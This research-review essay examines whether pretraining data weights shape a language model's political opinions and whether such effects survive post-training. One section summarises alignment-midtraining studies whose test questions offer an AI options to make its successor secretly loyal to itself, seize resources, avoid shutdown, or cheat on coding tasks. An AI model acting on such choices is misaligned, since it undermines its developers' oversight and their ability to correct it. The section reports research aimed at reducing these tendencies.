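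Researchers have recently built larger models from the writing of a single period. One of them, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete moral statements adapted from old opinion polls, such as whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paying job when her husband can support the household. After talking with Talkie and trying to predict its judgments, people thought less highly of the morals of a century ago than people who did the same with GPT-5.5.

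This result is about the participants. The researchers chose 12 questions that suited their purpose and fixed one completion for each, favoring the position Talkie took most often, so the experiment did not measure the distribution of Talkie's answers. They also warn that these answers do not establish what people believed in 1930. Talkie's corpus comes from people who could write, publish and have their work preserved, and the earliest polls the researchers used date from 1936.

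Talkie's developers also released a twin model with the same architecture and training budget, trained on modern web text. Yakura and colleagues did not use it, but giving both models the same opinion survey would be an unusually clean comparison between two corpora. The comparison would still change all of the text at once, including its subjects, vocabulary and scanning errors. It would therefore help show the effect of the largest possible change of corpus, but would leave open the effect of changing a weight by ten points.

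*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, TypewriterLM, and lists several others, including a family of models whose training text ends at different dates between 1913 and 1946. Comparing these models could show how opinions change as later writing is added to the training text, though this would test the effect of adding text rather than reweighting it. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge and general ability, but not its opinions.

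Opinion surveys might not work well on these models. TypewriterLM's base model answered 27.9% of the questions correctly on a hard science test, where guessing would give about 25%. A model that does so poorly on multiple-choice questions may well choose survey answers by their label or position. Post-training also brings back modern attitudes through instructions written by people or models today. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues limited the replies in their fine-tuning data to words from the historical source passages, apart from common function words. *Chronologic* (2026) also raises the concern that a model trained on old text may still not speak from any particular viewpoint, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s.

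Comparisons between models from different countries are even harder to interpret. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. The two companies use different training data, but they also use different post-training and have different regulators, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

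No published experiment appears to have trained models from scratch on the same sources in different proportions and then measured their political opinions. Cost explains this for large models, but small ones can be trained on consumer graphics cards, as Jiang and colleagues did with their 124-million-parameter models. Someone could use the same tweets to train a series of models in which Republicans wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text, and plot how often each model praises Anthony Fauci. The plot would show whether opinions change in proportion to the Republican share of the text, more slowly than it, or abruptly at some point, though models that small would not establish what happens in a commercial assistant.

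## Whether early training effects survive later training

The models that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state media gave more favourable answers about the Chinese government even after a short round of instruction tuning. Commercial developers fine-tune on far more examples, including some that show the model how to handle sensitive requests, and then add reinforcement learning. Changing the pretraining mixture is of little use to them if this post-training removes the effect.

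The best evidence on whether early training effects survive later training comes from experiments on other values, such as honesty in AI systems and concern for animals. Nearly all of these experiments added new text to the training data.

### What remained after identical post-training

Tice and colleagues ran the most complete experiment, because they gave whole pretrained models the same post-training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The test had 4,174 questions, each offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The secret option counts as misaligned, as do choices to seize resources or avoid shutdown.

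The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and wrote the added documents to match them. They based the other 1,503 questions on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. For post-training, they used 2.15 million example conversations and then more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI.

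| Training text | Kind of change | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | None | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Text about AI removed | Weights of existing text | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | New text | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | New text | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
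| Misaligned examples added in midtraining only | New text | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Aligned examples added in midtraining only | New text | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |

Removing text about AI is the only one of these changes that resembles reweighting. It is equivalent to treating the removed documents as a single source, setting that source's weight to zero, and raising the weight of everything else by about 10%. This lowered the base model's rate on article questions by 14 percentage points. After post-training, about 10 points of that difference (70%) remained when the prompt included the instruction "You are an AI assistant", but only 4 points (about 30%) remained without it.

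Some of the original 14 points may have other causes. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and took the unfiltered model's pretraining from an earlier project. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, which moves its average toward 50% regardless of its values. The blocklist was also broad, removing technical writing about machine learning along with stories about murderous robots.

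The aligned examples had a larger and more durable effect, lowering the rate on article questions by 36 points before post-training and 29 points after it. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the models' rates roughly unchanged.

However, a developer may be able to get a similar result without the added documents. The Allen Institute's own finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model made misaligned choices 14% of the time on the article questions, close to the 12% for the model with aligned examples throughout. Olmo 3 had different pretraining data and more post-training, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these made the difference.

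The model with misaligned examples throughout ended up better than the one trained on the original corpus, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on examples of it. But when they added misaligned examples only in midtraining, the post-trained model did worse than the one trained on the original corpus, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

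Adding aligned examples only in midtraining took about 500 million tokens of new text, compared with 5.5 billion for adding them throughout. It had a slightly larger effect on the base model, but less of the effect survived post-training. Because the amount and the timing changed together, the experiment doesn't show which made the effect last. Adding examples only in midtraining also did less damage to other abilities. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49% with the original corpus, 48% with text about AI removed, 47% with aligned examples in midtraining only, and 45% with aligned examples throughout. Most of the loss from adding examples throughout came from a few tests, such as one on everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55%. With a single run of each model, some of these differences could be due to chance.

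### How close the test is to the added text

The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the models did more than memorize answers from the matching documents. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets ask what an AI would do in a dramatic situation, so the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of whether the effect generalizes.

Tice and colleagues also tried less closely matched text, including about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind and reliable AI characters, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories contained more tokens than the documents about specific dilemmas but improved the models' choices far less. Even those more closely matched documents hardly changed the base models' scores on a questionnaire about general personality traits, such as extraversion. They lowered some scores for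 manipulativeness and callousness, but post-training removed most of those differences.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned examples, another on as many tokens of misaligned ones, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, especially on the textbook questions.

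In ordinary conversations, the copy with aligned examples and the copy with misaligned examples behaved about equally well on most tests, and on average both behaved better than the unchanged copy. The copy with misaligned examples did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model had to act, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

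OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by focusing the model on AI behaviour, whether or not the AI in them behaved well. If something similar happens with politics, giving more weight to text about rent control could change how a model discusses the subject without moving it toward the side the text favours. An experimenter could test this by upsampling text from each side in separate runs.

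### What later training leaves open

Post-training can preserve an earlier tendency if its examples are compatible with it, and quickly remove it if they are not. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

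They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one kind of document, mixed with ordinary text. After some general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments where the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. Then they tested the model on voyages where the two rules required different crews. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments that fitted only one rule. The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

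| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% fit only the cheapest-crew rule | 2% fit only the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Cheapest crew | 5% | 0% | 38% |

Only 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, distinguished between the rules. A model that followed the charter would get those 164 wrong, while a model that always chose the cheapest crew would get every assignment right. The other 98% fit both rules, so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter.

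The conflicting examples also changed models that had never seen the charter documents, so the fall from 90% to 13% overstates how much of midtraining's effect was lost. The charter documents' advantage over unrelated text is the fairer measure, and it fell from 53 points to 8. Using about a billion tokens of charter documents instead of 190 million raised the final figure only from 13% to 17%.

The effect of midtraining on the cheapest-crew rule was more durable. After fine-tuning with 2% charter examples, that model still followed the charter 39 points less often than the model midtrained on unrelated text. This may be an exception, because Baines and colleagues did not find similar resistance in their smaller models and usually trained only one model per condition.

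The charter-midtrained models with and without the 164 conflicting examples assigned crews differently, but they knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to endorse following rules over making a profit. A developer who tests a reweighted model only by asking for its opinions could miss this kind of change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even when the task did not favour either rule. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents made a difference of 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them, but still chose the cheapest crew. This may be because supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to copy, while reinforcement learning rewards any successful method the model finds.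 Comparing prices may be easier to learn than applying the charter's rules in order.

### Where Olmo 3's values changed

The effect of a training stage depends on what its examples or rewards favour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) compares the values of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model after pretraining and after each later stage. Its test uses 43,960 requests in which an answer has to favour one of two values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. Another model judged which value each answer favoured more. The researchers then gave each of 265 values a score, much like a chess rating, so that a value with score s_i should win against one with score s_j with probability

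exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

The ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during preference optimization. An earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because Olmo 3's rewards depended only on whether answers were verifiably correct. Rewards can also target values directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training did not cover.

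Supervised fine-tuning made Olmo 3 more cautious, and preference optimization then made it less cautious. Preference optimization can only teach a model to favour something that differs between the two answers in a pair. Bhatia and colleagues saw little change from it because both answers mostly took the same political side, whereas Olmo 3's pairs probably differed in how willing the answers were to comply with risky requests.

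Part of the measured change may reflect how often the model refuses requests. For some values, the test's example of a strongly favourable answer is a refusal, so a model that refuses more will appear to have adopted several values at once. The researchers wrote a second test to avoid refusals, and the scores for many values still changed together. The scores are also relative, so they don't show how much more or less often the model acted on a value.

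These results do not show that pretraining contributes little to a model's values, because all the later models came from the same base model, with no second base model pretrained on different data for comparison. Post-training could greatly change the values of two models pretrained on different data and still leave those values as far apart as before.

### Compassion toward animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary post-training data seldom mention. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 synthetic documents, mostly reports that presented this concern as good professional practice. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They asked both copies 26 questions about animals and had another model score the replies.

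| Further training on ordinary instructions | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage over the answers disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. However, both copies of the model had learned from text in favour of animals, so the final scores don't show that the documents' effect had disappeared entirely. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh instead compared animal documents with documents about urban density, the animal documents made a model more compassionate toward people, and that difference survived instruction training. The initial advantage over the answers may also be partly due to quantity, since the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

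They suggest that their effect faded faster than Tice and colleagues' because they added documents to a model that had already gone through post-training. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning still reduced compassion sharply. The amount of text may also explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many tokens even when they added text only in midtraining. However, the charter experiment shows that using a lot of text doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

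Whether early effects survive also depends on the subject of the later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a base model midtrained on 3,000 compassion documents. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 general requests, such as brainstorming and summarizing, it scored 35.7%. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. General requests teach a model how to answer open-ended questions like those on the test, while coding examples mostly leave that behaviour unchanged.

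This fits the other experiments, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the coding examples taught the model to write more thorough answers. Those examples also raised its score on a broader English test of moral reasoning from 58.0% to 71.9%, while general requests lowered it to 46.4%. Every model that Seawell and colleagues compared had seen the compassion documents, so they cannot tell a loss of compassion from a general decline in answer quality.

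### Demonstrations and descriptions

Developers want early training to cover situations that are missing from post-training. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter, which has seven rules that can determine the choice of crew. All seven appeared in the midtraining documents. The fine-tuning examples always followed the charter this time, but only five of the rules ever determined the choice in them. The models learned those five rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had trained on the charter documents.

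On voyages that depended on the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%.

Much of the help came from documents with worked examples of specific assignments. About half of the charter documents had these, and the rest discussed the rules in general terms. Baines and colleagues replaced all the worked examples with the same amount of general discussion and repeated the experiment with a smaller Gemma 3 model, using fine-tuning examples that fitted both rules. The model followed the charter 65% of the time with worked examples, 37% with only general discussion, and 22% after unrelated text.

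Fine-tuning can weaken rules that its examples leave out. In another experiment, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They taught the models eight rules in midtraining and used four of them in the fine-tuning examples. The models became better at those four and worse at the other four. The examples did not contradict the missing rules, but they repeatedly showed programs that did not use them.

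This may help explain why Tice and colleagues' documents worked well on their own questions. The documents show an AI in a particular dilemma, the action it takes and its reasons for rejecting the alternative. They are therefore close to demonstrations, even though they look like news articles or textbook chapters.

### What reweighted political text would have to survive

Existing political text has few of the features that made these effects last. It mostly shows people arguing with one another, seldom shows an AI assistant answering a user's question about a topic such as rent control, and wasn't written to match the questions in an opinion survey. Giving this text more weight does not add new examples of an assistant answering political questions.

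Olmo 3's post-training conversations contain about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, according to Ceron and colleagues. If a developer reweights the pretraining corpus toward conservative views and then uses those conversations, the two stages will conflict on some questions. The charter experiment suggests that a few clear examples could determine the outcome. The effect of reweighting is more likely to survive on subjects that post-training examples rarely mention, or where those examples fit several opinions equally well.

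Post-training preserved between 30% and 70% of the difference that removing text about AI made to the filtered model, which gives a very rough idea of how much of a reweighting effect might survive. Suppose reweighting raises a base model's support for rent control from 40% to 44%. If post-training preserved the same share of that difference, the finished assistant's support would be only 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than with the original data weights. Nobody has shown that political opinions fade at the same rate. But if only 1.2 points remained, an experimenter would need about 26,000 sampled answers per model to detect the difference reliably on a single question, compared with about 2,400 for the original 4 points.

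## Choosing mixture weights to reach an opinion target

If post-training removes half of a shift in opinion, a developer could aim for twice the shift in pretraining. The developer would need to forecast how each mixture changes each answer and search for the mixture whose predicted answers are closest to the target.

Let t_q be the target population's distribution of answers to survey question q, and m_q(π) the distribution from a model trained with mixture weights π. Let d be the distance between the two, for example one minus the representativeness score. The developer wants the weights that minimize

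Σ_q c_q × d(m_q(π), t_q)

within these limits:

- task loss with π ≤ task loss with the current weights + ε
- π_k T / N_k ≤ R_k for every source k
- π_k ≥ 0 for every source, and Σ_k π_k = 1

The limit on task loss stops the model from becoming much worse at mathematics, coding and factual questions. The limit R_k is the largest number of passes the developer will make over source k, which holds N_k tokens, in a run of T tokens. The numbers c_q set how much each question counts. If they are all equal and the survey has thirty questions on guns and two on housing, the chosen mixture will mostly fit opinions on guns.

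In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues call it impractical to solve problems of this kind directly. According to *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), no search is necessary if the training text and the target text have the same distribution within every source, because the best weights for predicting the target text are then the proportions of each source in it. Training text rarely meets this condition, which is close to the one pollsters rely on when they poststratify, so a developer usually has to search for the weights.

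### Searching with proxy models

The search can follow the usual proxy-and-regression procedure, with survey answers as the outcome. The sources would be ones that differ in the opinions they contain, such as news sites with different editorial lines. With 20 sources, the rule behind *Olmix* requires 63 proxy models.

The formula for a perfect predictor of the mixture suggests what to fit. For a question with two answers, it gives

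support_q = Σ_k π_k a_qk s_qk / Σ_k π_k a_qk,

where s_qk is the support expressed in source k and a_qk is how likely the prompt is in that source. With 20 sources there are 39 unknowns per question, which is a lot to estimate from 63 noisy measurements. If the developer estimates the a's separately, by training one small model on each source, only 20 unknowns remain.

Real models may respond more steeply than this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took Pew questions on which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ, and wrote 25 paraphrases of each question. They then fine-tuned three base models on eleven small datasets, in which the share of examples with one group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

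On questions that the datasets covered, a group that supplied more than half of the examples accounted for an even larger share of the model's answers. This also happened when the researchers compared full answer distributions, so counting only the most likely answer did not cause it. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data. The effect was weaker on questions that the datasets did not cover. There, the answers changed mainly as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and then levelled off.

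These models learned from answers to survey questions, so pretraining on ordinary articles could produce a different curve. A developer can allow for a steeper curve by adding an exponent to each answer's odds in the formula and by training more proxies near the mixture that looks best. The developer should also hold out whole topics when testing the forecast. If the fitted questions include three about abortion, testing on a fourth provides little evidence about whether the weights improve other opinions.

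### Where small proxies may fail

A proxy may be too small to express stable opinions, as the earlier results on answer labels suggest. It can also hide the effects of repetition. Suppose a source of 2 billion tokens makes up 5% of the mixture. A proxy trained on 10 billion tokens uses only a quarter of the source, while a full run of 1 trillion tokens repeats it 25 times. To reproduce that repetition, the developer would have to limit the proxy to 20 million distinct tokens from the source.

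The best number of passes over a dataset can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, sixteen passes over a collection of mathematical text worked better than eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed this, because the ranking depends on how much each option's loss changes with size.

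The researchers' remedy was to keep three candidates instead of one. For medical and legal text, they used models with up to 80 million parameters to choose three of seven repetition counts. Both sets of three included the best count for a model with 520 million parameters. They estimate that this takes about 66% less compute than testing all seven at the larger size. A developer could similarly test the three most promising mixtures on a larger model, then compare the shift in opinion as well as the ranking.

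### Kishino and colleagues' method

The nearest existing method chooses weights to make one model resemble another. In *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models*, Kishino and colleagues describe each model by a list of numbers, one per source. The number ℓ_k is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to text from source k. If the target model predicts a source much better than the model in training does, that source gets more weight:

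π_k = π′_k exp((ℓ_target,k − ℓ_k)/τ) / Σ_j π′_j exp((ℓ_target,j − ℓ_j)/τ).

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The temperature τ controls how far the new weights can move from the reference weights π′. Suppose news, forums and code have reference weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the target model's advantage is 0.2 on news, 0.2 on forums and 0.9 on code. With τ = 1, the new weights are about 42%, 25% and 33%.

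The differences shrink as the model learns, so the researchers recalculate the weights throughout a first training run. They then use the geometric average of those weights as a fixed mixture for a second run.

They tested the method by training a 124-million-parameter model on about 5 billion tokens from 17 sources in the Pile. They measured the model's distance from the target model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to text. With two Google models as targets, the chosen weights gave a final distance 17% to 24% lower than the Pile's original weights did.

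Another target was a model of the same size that they had trained with four times the usual weight on code-related sources. They compared reweighting with knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the target's probabilities for every token.

| Training method | KL divergence, trained from scratch | KL divergence, starting from a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4.93 | 4.54 |
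| Weights from the formula | 3.42 | 2.84 |
| Distillation combined with next-token prediction | 3.33 | 2.40 |
| Distillation alone | 2.65 | 1.43 |

Reweighting achieved 66% of the reduction from distillation alone when the model started from scratch, and 55% when it started pretrained. This is a good result for a method that changes only 17 numbers, but the test was favourable because the target's character came from reweighting the same sources. The formula recovered the target's true weights only roughly.

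Kishino and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not which opinions they express. Two models can predict news articles about equally well and still give different answers about rent control, because few tokens in an article depend on the article's position. The method also needs a target model, and no existing model expresses the opinions of, say, all Australian adults. A developer could replace the text scores with the gap between the model's and the public's answers to each survey question. But then the formula would no longer apply directly, because it matches each source with its own score, and no survey question belongs to a single source.

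The researchers also derived a version that measures how training on each source changes predictions on the others and corrects the mixture weights accordingly. With Google's code model as the target and a model trained from scratch, this correction lowered the final distance from 20.1 to 11.7 when they updated the mixture weights during training. The correction takes a lot of compute for large models, and it did not consistently help when they averaged the weights into one fixed mixture.

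### How much weight a small source can carry

Suppose the 2-billion-token source in the example above is one community's writing. With 25 passes, it fills 5% of a 1-trillion-token run, but with a cap of four passes, it can fill at most 0.8%.

The cap of four passes comes from experiments that repeated an entire corpus, whereas in a mixture the model sees new text between repetitions. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source with plentiful text, and the best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20.

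*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) got the lowest loss from only about five passes over mathematical text, and from fewer over code, Wikipedia and medical text. A single pass over each of its scarce sources would fill between 2.5% and 10% of the training run. A single pass over the community's writing would fill 0.2%, which is closer to the conditions where 15 to 20 passes worked best.

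*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* estimates the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, as

2.7 × (training tokens / parameters)^0.24.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, that is about nine passes. This is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, trained by repeating the whole corpus.

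The table shows what each limit would allow under the following assumptions. The community writes only about politics, and 65% of its passages on rent control are in favour. Other political text makes up 7% of the training run, and 35% of its passages on rent control are in favour. Both sources discuss rent control equally often.

| Basis for the limit | Passes | Largest share of the run | All rent control passages in favour |
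|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an entire corpus | 4 | 0.8% | 38% |
| Best for mathematical text in a mixture | 5 | 1.0% | 39% |
| Repeated tokens worth half as much as new ones | 9 | 1.8% | 41% |
| Best for a scarce source in a mixture | 15–20 | 3–4% | 44–46% |
| No limit (the developer's plan) | 25 | 5% | 48% |

A limit of four passes is therefore probably too strict for a small source in a large mixture, but most of these results don't support as many as 25. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that each additional pass did more harm than the one before, especially in larger models and with less unique text. The largest model in the mixture experiments had 805 million parameters.

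The studies also disagree about which text can be repeated more often. Li, Gu and colleagues found that easily predicted sources benefited from more passes, while *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* found that repeating such text became harmful sooner. Forum posts are hard to predict, so the first result suggests a low limit for them and the second a higher one. All these limits are based on loss on unseen text, and nobody appears to have tested how repetition affects opinions. A developer could train one proxy at four passes and another at fifteen to see whether the extra passes change the model's answers or only make it reproduce posts verbatim.

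Reducing the weight of other political text doesn't require repeating any text. If the community's text makes up 4% of the training run, the developer could raise the share of passages in favour to 50% by cutting other political text from 7% to 4%. However, the model would train on less political text overall, so it would probably learn less about politics.

### Why opinion targets conflict

A developer who raises a forum's weight to change answers about rent control also changes the answers to every other question the forum influences. *TiKMiX* (2025), a method for adjusting weights during training, represents each source's effect on each test in a table S, with a row for each test and a column for each source. Multiplying S by the list of weights gives the expected effects on all the tests. If the rows were survey questions, the forum's column would show its effect on the answers to each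 one.

Suppose there are only two sources, and that answers change in proportion to the weights.

| Policy | Support in news | Support in forum | Target | Forum weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 35% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Stricter gun laws | 50% | 80% | 53% | 10% |
| Nuclear power | 60% | 30% | 54% | 20% |

No single weight meets all the targets. A forum weight of about 27% minimizes the total squared error and gives 43% support for rent control, 58% for gun laws and 52% for nuclear power. A developer who chose the weight for rent control alone would overshoot the target for gun laws by 12 points.

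With n sources, a developer can usually match at most n − 1 independent targets. These targets can cover more than n − 1 questions, because people's answers to related questions are correlated. Matching the targets may still require a negative weight for some source, which is impossible.

Finer sources give more control. A developer could divide each of 24 topics into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral text, making 72 sources. That would require 219 proxy models under the *Olmix* rule, and the smaller sources would reach their repetition limits sooner. The developer would also depend on a classifier to label each document's position, and the extra weight would then go less to a group of people than to a set of conclusions.

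Conflicts of this kind have appeared in fine-tuning. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, prompted models to answer as members of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. They asked how important God is in the person's life and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. They then fine-tuned a Polish model, Bielik, on other survey answers from the five groups it had represented worst. The error fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But the worst-represented groups changed from American groups to elderly Chinese people, which the average alone would not show.

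### Alternatives to reweighting

A developer who already has the survey answers can use them more directly, by fine-tuning on them. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how someone from a given country would answer a question, and fine-tuned them to bring the probabilities of the options closer to that country's real distribution.

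Calibration adjusts a model's reported answers without changing the model. In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to predict human answer distributions from models' answer distributions, then applied it to other questions.

If the developer only wants to know what the public thinks, it is enough to correct the final estimate. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, combined simulated answers from many people with real answers from a few:

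estimate = λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer).

The second average covers only the people who were interviewed. Suppose a model predicts 70% support in the population and 68% among 100 interviewed people, but 50% of those interviewed are actually in favour. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + 50 − 68 = 52%. A smaller λ gives the model less influence.

An older method trains a model to express chosen positions. Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI described it in 2021 in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wrote position statements on eight sensitive subjects, had a professional writer answer 80 questions in line with those statements, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the answers.

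| Method | Human data | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey fine-tuning (Cao and colleagues) | 6,841 answer distributions | Similarity to real distributions rose from 0.61 to 0.82 for one Llama 3 model | Predictions of a country's answers |
| Calibration (Kambhatla and colleagues) | As few as 5 examples | Similarity rose by 16.3% on average | Reported distributions |
| Corrected estimates (Krsteski and colleagues) | 100 people's answers | Average error fell from 35–86% to 3–5% | One estimate at a time |
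| PALMS (Solaiman and Dennison) | 80 written answers | Raters found replies closer to the chosen positions | Replies on the chosen subjects |

The accuracy figures use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some gains are also less impressive than they look. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model scored 0.79 even when the prompt named a randomly chosen country instead of the right one. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, rather than about particular countries. The fine-tuned model also scored about 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only 0.78 on new questions.

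Calibration may have had a similar effect. On World Values Survey questions, models from Anthropic, Mistral and the Allen Institute initially scored 47, 49 and 75 out of 100 when the researchers asked each question in several wordings. After calibration, all three scored 80.3, which suggests the regression had learned to give nearly the same distribution whatever the model answered. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that calibration made the match worse for some groups.

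The correction method relied mostly on the real answers. The best values of λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, and the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. Krsteski and colleagues point out that the simulated answers remain biased, so a user who talked to the model would notice no difference.

Only PALMS set out to change what a model says in its replies to users. The method was cheap and had little effect on other abilities, as most test scores stayed within 1% of the original model's. The largest models improved most, which is another reason not to assume that small proxies will show the full size of an effect. But PALMS taught one position on each subject, chosen by the researchers, and did not try to reproduce the disagreement in a population.

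Developers could combine these ideas by fine-tuning a model on its own answers to survey questions, mixed in the same proportions as the public's answers. The results of Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that developers would have to correct for exaggeration, and that fine-tuning can override what a model learned earlier. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought each of eleven Llama models close to equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans, even those that had sided almost entirely with one party.

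Reweighting takes far more compute than any of these methods because it requires training dozens of proxy models and a new pretraining run. It would be worth that compute only if it improved answers that nobody trained the model to give. An experiment should therefore compare the reweighted model with one pretrained on the original mixture and fine-tuned on the survey questions that the developer used to choose the weights. If the fine-tuned model matches public opinion as closely on held-out topics and in ordinary conversation, there is little reason to reweight the corpus.

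## Which population the model should represent

Before searching for mixture weights, a developer has to decide whose answers the model should match. That decision can change which side of an issue the target answers favour.

Suppose the relevant text in a corpus comes from three countries whose people disagree about some policy. The largest country has 1.4 billion people, 30% of whom support the policy, and wrote 10% of the text. The middle one has 330 million people, 60% of whom support it, and wrote 85%. The smallest has 10 million people, 90% of whom support it, and wrote 5%. Each country's text divides on the policy in the same proportions as its people.

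| What counts equally | Weight of largest country | Weight of middle country | Weight of smallest country | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 19% | 1% | 36% |
| Countries | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| Documents | 10% | 85% | 5% | 58.5% |

Counting countries equally gives a person in the smallest country 140 times the influence of a person in the largest. If people are counted equally, the smallest country has so little influence that the total would fall by only half a percentage point if all its supporters changed their minds. The corpus comes within 1.5 points of the equal-country figure, although its weights are far from equal. To count people equally, the developer would have to raise the largest country's share of the text from 10% to 80%.

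### The candidate populations

The people who wrote the corpus are the easiest population to represent, because a model trained on unweighted text already learns from them. The case for representing them is strongest when a researcher wants a record of what people have written. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) lists studying the internet as a cultural artifact among the uses of a model that matches a population. But nobody chose these writers to speak for anyone else. It would be hard to defend giving Singapore's state media more influence on the model than China's just because Singapore's have more English pages in the corpus.

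A developer could represent the model's users, since they ask the questions and are affected by the answers. But the answers often affect other people too. If a letting agency uses a model to screen tenants, the users are the agents, and the applicants are not represented. The choice is also partly circular, because people who find a model's views alien may stop using it and so leave the target population.

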